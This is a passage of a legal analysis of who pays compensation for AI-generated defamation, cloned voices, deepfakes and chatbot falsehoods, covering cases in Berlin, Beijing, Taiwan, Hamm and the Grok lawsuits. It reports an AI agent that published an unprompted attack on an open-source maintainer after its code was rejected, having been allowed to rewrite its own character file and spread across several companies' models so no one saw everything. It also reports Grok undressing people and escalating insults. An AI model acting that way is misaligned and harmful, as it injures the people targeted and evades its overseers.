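A more serious objection is that liability without fault burdens speech. English law once came close to strict liability for libel. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had to pay a barrister named Artemus Jones because it had given his name to a disreputable character it thought it had invented. In 1974, however, the US Supreme Court forbade states to impose liability without fault for defamation on publishers and broadcasters, fearing that publishers who had to guarantee every fact would also withhold true ones.

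An AI company might react the same way. It cannot tell in advance which accurate statements it could prove in court, so it might block questions about politicians' corruption trials along with questions about teachers. Its users have an interest in receiving information, though the company has no opinion of its own that needs protection. Strict liability would also treat a chatbot more harshly than a newspaper that printed the same sentence after careful research.

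The objection is much weaker when a system accuses a private individual of a crime without a source. Few people would miss such answers, and a company can prevent most of them by requiring a source. A strict rule limited to those cases would cover the teacher without affecting reporting on public figures. The main difficulty would be deciding who counts as private, since a parent who runs for the school board may become a public figure without realizing it.

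The European Parliament sought a different limit in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, and other operators would have had to disprove fault. The draft covered immaterial harm only if it was significant and led to a verifiable economic loss, and it capped compensation for such harm at €1 million. The teacher, who lost no salary, would have received nothing under either rule. The Commission did not adopt the plan. Its own 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, kept the fault requirement, and the Commission later withdrew it.

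The debate revived after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute says that several members of the Parliament see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses unprotected. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that later in October, Socialists and Greens called in the chamber for new liability rules, while the centre-right answered that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The comparison works for an agent that damages a company's computers, but a false sentence does harm through the people who believe it. A new act based on that comparison could leave the teacher, as the Product Liability Directive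 does, with a claim only if she falls ill.

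## Awards for AI-made images and voices

Courts have already awarded compensation over AI-made voices, pictures and videos under ordinary liability rules, while legislators are still debating liability without fault. Most of the defendants had deliberately used someone's voice or likeness, so the judges had little difficulty establishing fault.

### Voices with a market price

The claimant in the Berlin voice case was Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis's films into German, according to The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025). A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos mocking the government. Each video ended by directing viewers to the YouTuber's online shop, which sold "woke zero" T-shirts. The YouTuber signed an undertaking to stop but refused to pay €2,000 per video.

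The YouTuber argued that the software had suggested the voice, that he had bought the right to use it, and that the videos were satire. LG Berlin II (2025) rejected all three arguments. The judges saw no difference between cloning a voice with AI and having a human impersonate it, which a Hamburg court found in 1989 to violate personality rights. Some viewers had named the actor in the comments. Paying the software provider gave the YouTuber no rights, because nothing showed that the actor had given the provider his consent. The satire targeted the government, not the actor, whose voice the YouTuber used to draw clicks to the shop.

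The judges based the amount on market evidence. The actor's agent testified that the actor is the most-booked advertising voice in Germany and that his fees for adverts with pictures start at about €1,800 for limited use. Because the channel was fairly large and the use had no end date, the judges considered at least €2,000 per video appropriate, but they could not award more than he had claimed. He also recovered €1,155.80 in lawyers' fees, the only part of the award that required fault.

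The judges called the interference serious, partly because viewers might think the actor shared the YouTuber's politics. The €4,000 award included nothing for this harm because the actor had claimed only the licence fee. That fee was based on his usual advertising work, so it doesn't reflect that he might have refused this job at any price.

A voice actor in Beijing won much more. The Beijing Internet Court published the case in September 2025 as one of eight examples of AI disputes, and National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* (2025) gives them in English. A media company had hired the actor to record a text and owned the copyright in the recording. It passed the audio to a software company, which used it to build a text-to-speech product. Other firms resold the product, and the voice appeared in works on several popular apps.

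The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay for the actor's financial loss, which it estimated from their conduct, the market value of similar products and the number of views. Press reports put the award at 250,000 yuan, about €32,000. The three firms further down the chain were not at fault and owed no damages, though one had to apologise. The actor had also claimed for emotional harm, but the court compensated only the financial loss.

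Another Beijing claimant was a well-known expert on education and parenting. A live-streamer promoted family education books for a bookseller using footage of the expert's lectures and a clone of the expert's voice. The bookseller had not made the clone and apparently had not asked for one, but the court held it jointly liable with the streamer because it had commissioned the promotion, profited from it and could have checked whether the expert had agreed. The bookseller had to apologise and pay for financial loss and legal expenses.

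### Companions, face swaps and a cartoon

The other Beijing cases show what courts do when there is no obvious market rate. In one, a bookkeeping app let users create "AI companions" and choose a relationship with them, such as boyfriend or mother. Many users created a companion with the name and photographs of a celebrity, identified only as He. The company's algorithm recommended the character to other users, and the app invited people to upload pictures and phrases, including flirtatious lines, to make it more lifelike.

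The company said users had supplied the material, but the court held that the company was responsible for the content as a provider because it had organised and encouraged those users through its rules and algorithms. Creating a virtual person whom strangers could treat as a lover or relative violated He's rights to name and likeness, as well as He's dignity and personal freedom. The company had to apologise publicly and compensate He for emotional and financial harm.

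A company that offered face-swapping for a fee turned a video blogger's clips into templates, replacing his face with another. Because viewers did not recognise him, the court found no violation of his right to his likeness. But the company had processed his facial data without consent, so the court ordered it to apologise and compensate him for emotional distress. The judges thought that any claim over the creative work in the videos belonged in a separate action.

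In the case Cheng describes, the man who turned a fellow group member's profile photo into a bare-breasted cartoon also had to apologise publicly and pay for emotional distress. The pictures he posted in the group had prompted vulgar comments about her, so the court found that they injured her reputation as well as her right to her likeness. The deformed figure he sent her privately could not lower her standing because nobody else saw it, but the judges held that it humiliated her and so violated her general personality right. A victim in China can therefore have a claim over an AI image that no third party has seen, if it is degrading enough.

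The court's summaries help show who pays and for what kind of harm, but they give no sums for the companion, the face swap, the cartoon or the bookseller.

### Pornography with real faces

The Taiwan High Court was more open about amounts in a judgment of 18 December 2024. A YouTube streamer and his assistant had put the faces of online celebrities onto performers in pornographic videos. From July 2020 they advertised clips on Twitter and sold access through Telegram. Six victims claimed NT$5 million (about €147,000) each in a civil action attached to the criminal case, which ended in prison sentences. The defendants admitted the rest of the claim but contested the amount, saying they could not afford it.

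The judges accepted that paying subscribers knew the videos were fake, because the Twitter account's name advertised face-swapping. But videos are easy to copy and hard to trace, so other people would see them without that context and believe them. This was enough to establish injury to reputation, so the judges did not need to say what the victims could have claimed if nobody had believed the videos.

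| Claimant | Videos | Award (NT$) | Per video (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6 | 3 | 200,000 | 66,667 |
| A7 | 4 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| A36 | 3 | 200,000 | 66,667 |
| A44 | 5 | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| A68 | 11 | 500,000 | 45,455 |
| A81 | 10 | 500,000 | 50,000 |

The awards, about €6,000 to €15,000 each, came to roughly 6 per cent of what the victims had asked for. The judges cited the parties' status and means and the gravity of the violation, but the number of videos explains nearly all the differences between the awards. Claimant A44, who had declared an income of little more than NT$7,000, received more than A7, who had declared over NT$760,000. The claimants offered no evidence of how famous they were, even after the judges prompted them, which may have lowered their awards. The judges also didn't mention what the two defendants had earned from subscriptions.

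### The Schumacher interview

In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* announced "the first interview" with Michael Schumacher on its cover. The former Formula One champion has not appeared in public since he suffered a brain injury while skiing in December 2013. A chatbot had produced his answers, and the magazine disclosed this only at the end of the article. Mezha's *Michael Schumacher's family receives compensation for interview generated by artificial intelligence* (2024) attributes the answers to Character.ai. The publisher, Funke, apologised and dismissed the editor.

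Schumacher's family obtained €200,000, according to TimesLIVE's *Schumacher's family win compensation for AI interview* (2024), which mentions both a Munich labour court judgment and a settlement. Labour courts handle disputes between employers and staff, so the judgment probably concerned the editor's dismissal and the money came from the settlement. The family confirmed only that its legal action had succeeded, and theScore's *Schumacher's family wins case against publisher over fake AI interview* gives the amount as "reportedly" €200,000.

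Funke's payment is the largest on record for AI-made content of this kind, but it is weak evidence of what a court would award, because no judge gave reasons for the amount and Funke may have paid extra to avoid a public trial. The sum is more than twice what Caroline of Monaco received for her invented interview, before adjusting for inflation. The cases are otherwise very similar, and the magazine could have hired a freelancer to make up the answers instead of using AI, as happened with Princess Soraya's invented interview in 1961.

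### What the sums have in common

| Case | Who paid | Paid for | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, cloned dubbing voice | YouTuber | Licence fee | €4,000 |
| Beijing, text-to-speech voice | Media company and software company | Financial loss | 250,000 yuan (about €32,000) |
| Beijing, educator's voice and image | Bookseller | Financial loss, legal expenses | Not stated |
| Beijing, virtual companion | App company | Emotional and financial harm | Not stated |
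| Beijing, face-swap templates | App company | Emotional distress | Not stated |
| Beijing, sexualised cartoon | User | Emotional distress | Not stated |
| Taiwan, faked pornography | Two makers | Injury to reputation | NT$200,000 to 500,000 each (about €6,000 to €15,000) |
| Schumacher interview | Publisher | Settlement | Reportedly €200,000 |

Judges can explain an award for commercial use more easily than one for humiliation. The Berlin judges could start from an agent's testimony about fees, while the Taiwanese judges went straight from a list of factors to a figure. Awards for commercial use aren't necessarily larger. Each Taiwanese victim received more than the Berlin actor, although the largest court award in the table went to a voice actor whose work circulated widely. The table can't support a firmer ranking because four sums are unstated and one was settled privately. Its cases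 are also not a random sample, since the Beijing court chose its examples to teach a lesson and parties often keep settlements secret.

Few of the defendants who paid were developers. The software company in the Beijing voice case clearly was one, and the companion app's operator came close because it ran its own process for training the characters. The face-swapping company bought its technology from someone else, and the remaining defendants were users or businesses that published or commissioned the content. The table includes no company behind a general-purpose chatbot or image generator. Baidu, which lost in Nanjing over its AI's text, had to apologise but paid Li nothing.

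The two firms closest to being developers had also set out to use a particular person's identity, or encouraged others to. Neither case shows what the schoolteacher could expect from a company whose chatbot invented a conviction without anyone intending it. In Taiwan, two men who deliberately made and sold pornography with their victims' faces had to pay about as much per victim as the German and Italian illustrations of the teacher's claim assumed for a careless answer with 40 readers. The comparison is rough because courts in different countries set awards at different levels, but it makes the lower end of the estimates for her claim more plausible.

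### The lawsuits over Grok

In late December 2025 X let users ask Grok to edit pictures posted on the network, and many asked it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The provider of a widely used AI system could have to pay compensation here, because Grok's own account posted the pictures. These cases differ from the teacher's because users asked for the pictures.

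The first European order came from the Netherlands. Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online abuse, asked for a ban on using Grok to undress people who live there. X and its affiliate X.AI said they had installed filters, but shortly before the hearing Offlimits used Grok to make a video of an undressed person (The Brussels Times, *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*). The Amsterdam District Court (2026) granted the ban on 26 March 2026. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the judges expected both companies to prevent unlawful output even though users write the prompts. X may not offer Grok on its network while people can still use it to undress others in this way.

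The companies face a penalty of €100,000 for each day they disobey the ruling, up to €10 million. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that the daily penalty applies to each defendant and calls the ruling the first binding injunction in Europe against an AI image generator over such content. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives.

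The order gives the victims no money. Under Dutch law, any penalty would go to Offlimits, which won the order. Someone whose picture Grok altered would have to sue separately. Because the judges treated X.AI as the controller of Dutch residents' data, that person could cite the order to support a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, but the order is provisional and would not bind the court hearing the claim.

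An unnamed woman filed a class action for damages against xAI in California on 23 January 2026. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), she claims in part that the pictures defamed her by giving the false impression that someone had photographed her in a sexualised way. This argument is weak where the request to undress her appears directly above the picture, because readers then know the picture is fake. Civil-law courts can avoid this problem by treating the humiliation itself as the wrong, as the Beijing court did with the private picture.

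Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, relies instead on a California statute about sexual images. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint of 18 November 2026, which concerns a photo of her in a hijab and a fur coat. Users asked Grok for sexual versions, and it posted pictures of her in lingerie and without the hijab, and others with insults written on her forehead. She alleges that after she reported the pictures, X at first hid them only from her. She has not yet proved these allegations.

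She can claim either her actual loss or statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, rising to $250,000 if the defendants acted with malice. If a court counted ten pictures as ten violations, she would get between $15,000 and $500,000 without having to put a value on her distress. She also wants the companies' profits, punitive damages and an order requiring them to refuse requests to undress identifiable people. A licence fee could not measure what removing the hijab meant to her, so the statutory range suits her case better than the Berlin method.

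On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over sexualised images (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general accuse Elon Musk's companies of harming consumers by launching Grok without safeguards. Penalties in such cases normally go to the state. Minnesota introduced the first state ban on AI nude pictures. A federal judge refused to suspend it in September (Nieuws.nl, *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota*, 2026), but an appeals court has since paused it while xAI appeals.

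xAI has meanwhile sued one of its own users. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, it accuses a South Carolina man of generating child abuse images with Grok.

### New laws on deepfakes

Several European legislatures have responded to deepfakes, which are realistic AI imitations of real people, but few of the new rules say how much a victim should receive. In July 2025 the Danish government published a draft that would add a right over one's own face, voice and body to copyright law. Anyone could demand the removal of a realistic imitation of them made without their consent and claim compensation, though satire and parody would be exempt. The protection would last for 50 years after death. The draft set no fixed amounts, so judges would have to decide how much to award. The government wanted the law in force by 31 March 2026, and a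 Danish claimant would need to check whether parliament has passed it and in what form.

Spain's cabinet approved a preliminary draft on 13 January 2026 to replace the 1982 statute on honour, privacy and image. The new law would make it an unlawful intrusion to use an AI-simulated image or voice of someone without their consent. The draft must return to the cabinet before it goes to parliament, where, as a law on fundamental rights, it would need an absolute majority of the lower house. The existing statute already presumes harm from any unlawful intrusion, so victims would mainly gain certainty that a wholly artificial picture counts as an intrusion. In the meantime, Spain's data protection authority can fine people who share such pictures, but the victims receive none of the money. It fined one person €2,000 for sharing AI-made nude pictures of schoolgirls, and reduced this to €1,200 because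 the person admitted the breach and paid promptly.

Italy has gone further, though indirectly, through criminal law. Since October 2025 it has been a crime there to harm someone by spreading, without their consent, AI-made images, video or voices that can pass as genuine. Victims can therefore win non-material damages without showing a serious violation. The offence requires intent, so it does not help against a company whose system produced the image without anyone there knowing.

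A 2024 EU directive on violence against women covers sexually explicit deepfakes. By June 2027 member states must make it a crime to publish them without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, and must let victims seek full compensation from the offender. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 to ban AI services that undress people. The ban would bind the companies but does not provide for compensation.

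A South Korean law passed in December 2025 lets courts order news outlets and large online channels that knowingly spread false or manipulated information to pay victims up to five times their loss. The multiplier helps victims more when the loss is easy to prove, such as a cancelled advertising contract, than when the harm is shame.

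## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

Few of the defendants who have paid compensation for AI-made voices and pictures were developers. In the teacher's case there is little liability to divide, because one company trained the model, runs the chatbot and received her complaint. Often, though, one firm trains the model, another puts it on a website and a stranger types the question. The victim has to decide whom to sue, and the defendants have to work out who bears the cost.

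### What each party controls

The developer chooses the training data, trains the model to answer or decline certain questions, tests it and updates it. It usually knows little about what its customers will do with the model. The deployer decides what the system is for, writes the standing instructions that go to the model with every question, connects it to documents or web search, and deals with complaints. The user writes the prompt and decides what to do with the answer. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, an article on users' duties in Chinese law, Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) add that users also choose the settings and the situation. They argue that users normally have to label AI content and check it. But a parent who asks an honest question about a teacher can do almost nothing to prevent a false answer.

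The EU's 2024 AI Act uses different categories, whose definitions the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3*. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

A developer, as this section uses the term, is normally a provider under the EU AI Act. A business that pays a contractor to build a chatbot and runs it under its own name may be both provider and deployer, though according to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), it is unsettled how much involvement makes such a customer a provider. A parent who uses a chatbot at home is neither. A landlord who uses an AI agent to screen tenants is a user in this section, but a deployer under the Act if letting flats is the landlord's business.

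The EU AI Act's labels, such as "provider" and "deployer", do not decide who owes compensation. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) classed Google as a provider, but held that the Act did not help the two publishers in the case, because it only lets injured people complain to a market surveillance authority. A claimant might still cite a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness.

### Why the AI itself cannot pay

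An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it has no assets to pay compensation. China's Supreme People's Court takes the same view in its guidance of September 2026, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, and places responsibility on those who develop, provide or use AI. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day have their own legal status, but in 2020 it called this unnecessary. Legal personhood would help victims only if someone were required to fund the system, and a company could then use the arrangement to cap its own losses.

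Blaming an AI system can also hurt the victim if the system's share of the fault is later reassigned. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in fictional incidents, including a voice-cloning scam and a data loss. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36 per cent gave the AI some of it. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. Part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method.

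None of these accidents involved harm to reputation, and in civil-law countries professional judges would normally decide a claim like the teacher's. She is also hard to blame, since she never used the chatbot. But a claimant who had asked the chatbot about herself would be wise to argue from the start that the deployer, not "the AI", got the answer wrong.

### The clinic in Hamm

On 12 May 2026 the appeal court in Hamm, Germany, held that a business is responsible for a chatbot that an outside contractor built for it. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. When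 questioned further, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the rest of the website had never claimed they had.

The association sent a warning a week later. The clinic switched the chatbot off, then instructed it to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for specialist, and added a filter to block the word from its answers. The clinic admitted the mistake but refused to sign an undertaking or to pay €260 towards the association's costs.

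In court, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers involved no human decision. It said a contractor had developed the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which were correct. It also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes.

The judges answered that a company can act through technical means. In 2021 the Bundesgerichtshof had treated contracts assembled by a computer program as the work of the company that offered the program, although no employee looked at the individual contract. The Hamm judges saw no important difference between that case and the clinic's chatbot. The clinic had decided to run the chatbot and could set limits for it, as the quick repair showed. The judges did not regard the chatbot as a third party whose wrongdoing the clinic merely had to guard against. They also knew of no general public distrust of chatbots, and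 thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

A quick repair shows that the clinic could control the chatbot once it knew of the problem, but not that it could have foreseen the problem. The judges said, however, that even if the clinic had only had a duty to take care, it should have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications and should have tested the answers before launch. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a slanted question.

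The ruling is an injunction under unfair-competition law, which protects consumers from misleading advertising. The false answers made the doctors look better and harmed nobody's dignity, and the clinic had to pay only the €260 plus interest and the costs of the case. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The judges had allowed an appeal to the Bundesgerichtshof because the legal question was new.

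Marian Klingebiel, a lawyer who contributed to Eckert (2026), *Liability for AI*, thinks the principle may extend to personality rights. That seems right for deciding whose statement an answer is, but it does not settle who owes damages. The judges held the clinic responsible for its contractor under a provision of the Unfair Competition Act that covers only orders to stop or remove something. In a claim for money under the Civil Code, a company can escape liability for helpers it chose and supervised carefully, and the rule on helpers does not normally cover independent contractors. The teacher would have to show that the deployer itself was careless.

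A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own words. The airline had to compensate a passenger who had relied on the chatbot's wrong information about fares. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), both decisions suggest that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

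### Who pays in five situations

In the teacher's case, the developer runs the chatbot itself. The company controls the model, the service and the handling of complaints, so if anyone has to pay compensation, it is the company. The parents are not liable for asking. If the chatbot had taken the accusation from a website, the author of that page could also be liable.

Suppose instead that a tutoring agency runs a chatbot on a model bought from a developer, and the chatbot invents the conviction. Readers see the agency's name, and under the Hamm reasoning the statement is the agency's own. The agency was probably careless if it let a system meant for booking lessons answer questions about local teachers' pasts. The developer may also be liable if it knew that its model invented convictions and neither fixed this nor warned its customers. The agency's carelessness would be easier to prove, but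 the developer is more likely to be able to pay compensation.

A Chinese court has held two companies behind one AI product liable together. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that the court ordered them to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan in total over a tool that wrote fake recommendations for posting there. The case concerned unfair competition, and the money was for economic loss and expenses.

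When someone gets a chatbot to produce a slur, the user is the obvious defendant. On 10 March 2026, a user of X asked Grok, in vulgar German, to "roast" the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Grok produced an obscene text and, Reuters reports, then offered something more extreme or a different target. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* reports that the user was a pensioner, who shared the post and later deleted it or had it deleted.

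Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult. She asked prosecutors to assess whether X was also responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok’s Sexist Outburst*. Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint* reports that prosecutors in Bern have opened an investigation. A professor quoted in World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* thinks the user is the person most likely to be prosecuted.

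A civil court would probably start with the user too, because he wanted the insult. It is harder to say whether the company would also have to pay. Courts have reached different results in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable when its models reproduced song lyrics. According to the headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, control over an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not where the prompt was simple. The same month a Shanghai court held a user liable for infringing images and cleared the AI platform, as Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports.

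The user's request to Grok was deliberate, but it was simple and involved no trick to get round a safeguard. *Operational Agency* (2026), an American proposal for tracing responsibility through AI systems, would judge a user's guilt in light of what the system was known, or could be known, to do. That approach suits the Swiss case. The company and the user should both pay if the company knew that Grok wrote obscene insults on request, but only the user should pay if it took an hour of effort to wear down the system's refusals.

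People who republish a false answer they believed did not intend harm, but they chose to spread it. The man in Beijing who posted a video based on an AI-written script had to pay because he had not checked it. Professional publishers have the weakest excuse. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because a writer's AI tool had made up quotations from a software maintainer (Geerling, 2026, *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*). The writer could have found the error by e-mailing the maintainer.

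An ordinary parent who posts the accusation against the teacher to a chat group of 300 people is a harder case. German courts would ask whether the parent was careless. They let private people repeat press reports without checking them, because the press has its own duty to check, but that reasoning hardly fits a chatbot. The AI company might also have to pay for harm caused by the group's reaction. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, would not hold the company liable for such downstream harm. After the OLAF judgment, that seems too generous to the company when parents would naturally pass the accusation on.

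An AI agent can also publish an attack that nobody asked for. Such an attack had brought Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer with the invented quotations, to public attention days earlier. He volunteers for Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and had rejected a code change submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* describes how the agent searched his past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy, ego and fear of competition.

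The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator's account of a "social experiment" in automated programming. The agent had its own blog and used models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator mostly sent it short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. A file setting out the agent's character contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, and permission for the agent to rewrite the file. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

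Nobody has confirmed this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The operator would be liable in all three cases. Even if the attack was not deliberate, it was at least careless to let an agent publish articles about real people without reading them first.

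The developers are weaker defendants than the operator, because it is unclear whose model wrote the article and the operator was responsible for the agent's instructions. A German court might also award nothing, because the article's accusations of ego and fear are largely opinions, although Shambaugh says it also contained invented facts. The landlord whose agent called an applicant a thief is more likely to be held liable, because that accusation is a false statement of fact and the applicant knows whom to sue.

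| Situation | Pays first | May also have to pay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | Developer | Author of a false web page it relied on | Controls the model, the service and complaints |
| Bought-in model | Deployer | Developer, if its own carelessness contributed | Chose the purpose and speaks in its own name |
| Coaxed slur | User | Company running the system, if it was known to comply | Wanted the insult |
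| Republished answer | Person who republished it | Company behind the answer, for foreseeable repetition | Created the new audience |
| Agent's unprompted attack | Person or firm running the agent | Developer, in rare cases | Let it publish without review |

### One debt, several debtors

When several defendants are responsible for the same harm, most civil codes make them jointly and severally liable. Each owes the victim the whole sum, but she can collect it only once. Section 840 of the German Civil Code, Article 2055 of the Italian code and Article 942 of the Brazilian code apply this rule to torts, and French judges apply a similar one. Article 82 of the GDPR has its own version for controllers and processors involved in the same processing.

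Chinese law is less favorable to victims. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, if people act separately and their acts cause the harm only in combination, each pays their own share. They are jointly liable if they acted together, or if each act alone would have caused all the harm. The Supreme People's Court's guidance lets victims of accidents involving driver-assistance systems sue the driver and the manufacturer at the same time, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. Suing both does not by itself make each liable for all the damages.

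Suppose a court awards the teacher €8,000 against the tutoring agency and the developer, and finds the agency 70 per cent responsible. She can collect the full €8,000 from the agency, which can then claim €2,400 back from the developer. Lawyers call this recourse. If the agency is bankrupt, she can collect the €8,000 from the developer, which is left with a worthless claim for €5,600 against the agency. If each defendant owed only its own share, the agency's bankruptcy would leave her with €2,400.

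In practice the sums may differ, because German judges also consider how much each defendant was to blame. They might set €8,000 for an agency that ignored her complaint and €3,000 for a developer that never heard of it. The two would then be jointly liable only for the €3,000.

Joint liability can be hard on a defendant who bears little of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which a rich defendant bears 1 per cent of the fault, a poor one 98 per cent and the victim 1 per cent. Under full joint liability, the rich defendant could have to pay $99,000. Many American states therefore apply the rule only to defendants who bear more than half the fault. A 2026 Colorado law divides liability for certain discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers by relative fault. Nguyen and colleagues still suggest restoring joint liability for people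 who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims do not lose money when jurors shift blame.

### Contracts that shift the cost

Developers and deployers can agree in advance who will bear the loss through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to reimburse the other for claims by third parties. If the agency has promised to indemnify the developer, it must repay whatever the developer has to pay the teacher, even if the court blamed the developer for 30 per cent of the harm. If the developer has instead promised to indemnify the agency, the developer must repay what the agency has to pay.

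The teacher has signed nothing, so no such clause reduces what she can claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about contracts between deployers and providers. Between the parties, German law also prevents anyone from excluding liability for their own intentional wrongdoing in advance, and courts usually strike out standard terms that exclude gross negligence, even between businesses.

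Nguyen and colleagues expect large companies, such as Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's model, to be able to negotiate a sensible split of liability. A cosmetic clinic or a consumer has no such bargaining power and will usually accept the developer's standard terms. A chatbot company might require users to indemnify it for claims over its answers, but a European court would probably refuse to enforce that against a parent who asked an honest question.

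### Making the cheapest preventer pay

One way to choose among the defendants is to hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents in 1970, and the economist Steven Shavell later worked out much of the theory. If the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply has to pay for it, that party will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, which keeps the total cost of harm and precautions as low as possible.

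Suppose 500 businesses run chatbots on the same model (all figures here are invented). Together the chatbots make false accusations against 500 people a year, some of them far more often than others. Each accusation does €8,000 of harm, for a total of €4 million. The developer could prevent three in four accusations by spending €600,000 a year to train the model not to accuse private individuals without a source. Each business could achieve the same result with its own filter for €4,000. Or users could check all the answers about people, say a million a year. At five minutes each and €20 an hour, that would cost about €1.7 million and might catch half of the false accusations.

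| Who takes precautions | Yearly cost | Accusations prevented | Cost per accusation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €600,000 | 375 | €1,600 |
| All 500 businesses | €2,000,000 | 375 | €5,333 |
| Users | about €1,700,000 | 250 | about €6,700 |

Any of these precautions would be worth taking on its own, but the developer's is by far the cheapest. The developer should not necessarily be the only party liable, though, because 125 accusations remain after it acts. Suppose 100 of them come from 50 businesses that rate teachers, tenants or carers. Installing filters at those 50 would cost €200,000 and prevent another 75 accusations, at about €2,700 each. If all 500 businesses installed filters, each further accusation prevented would cost an average of over €21,000, far more than the harm.

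The 50 businesses have no financial reason to install filters if the developer always pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns of this effect wherever several parties can each reduce a risk but the law exempts one of them from liability. Joint liability, with recourse according to each party's contribution, gives both the developer and these businesses a reason to reduce the risk.

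The Hamm case fits the argument well. The developer of a general model cannot know which doctors at a clinic have specialist titles, but the clinic knew and could stop the false answers with an instruction and a word filter. A user who asks for an insult can prevent the harm by not asking for it.

Contracts can correct a court's poor choice between holding the developer or the deployer liable. If courts held only the 500 businesses liable, each could pay the developer €1,200 for a safer model instead of spending €4,000 on a filter. The businesses would struggle to organise a joint payment, but the developer could offer the safer model at a higher price.

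### Where the argument runs into trouble

Developers lose most of their control when they publish a model for anyone to download. They cannot update the copies, see the complaints or stop someone from removing the safeguards. Whoever runs a copy can usually prevent harm more easily. A developer could still be careless in releasing a model, for instance if it knew that the model readily made up criminal accusations, but holding it liable for every later modification would make it pay for choices it could not influence.

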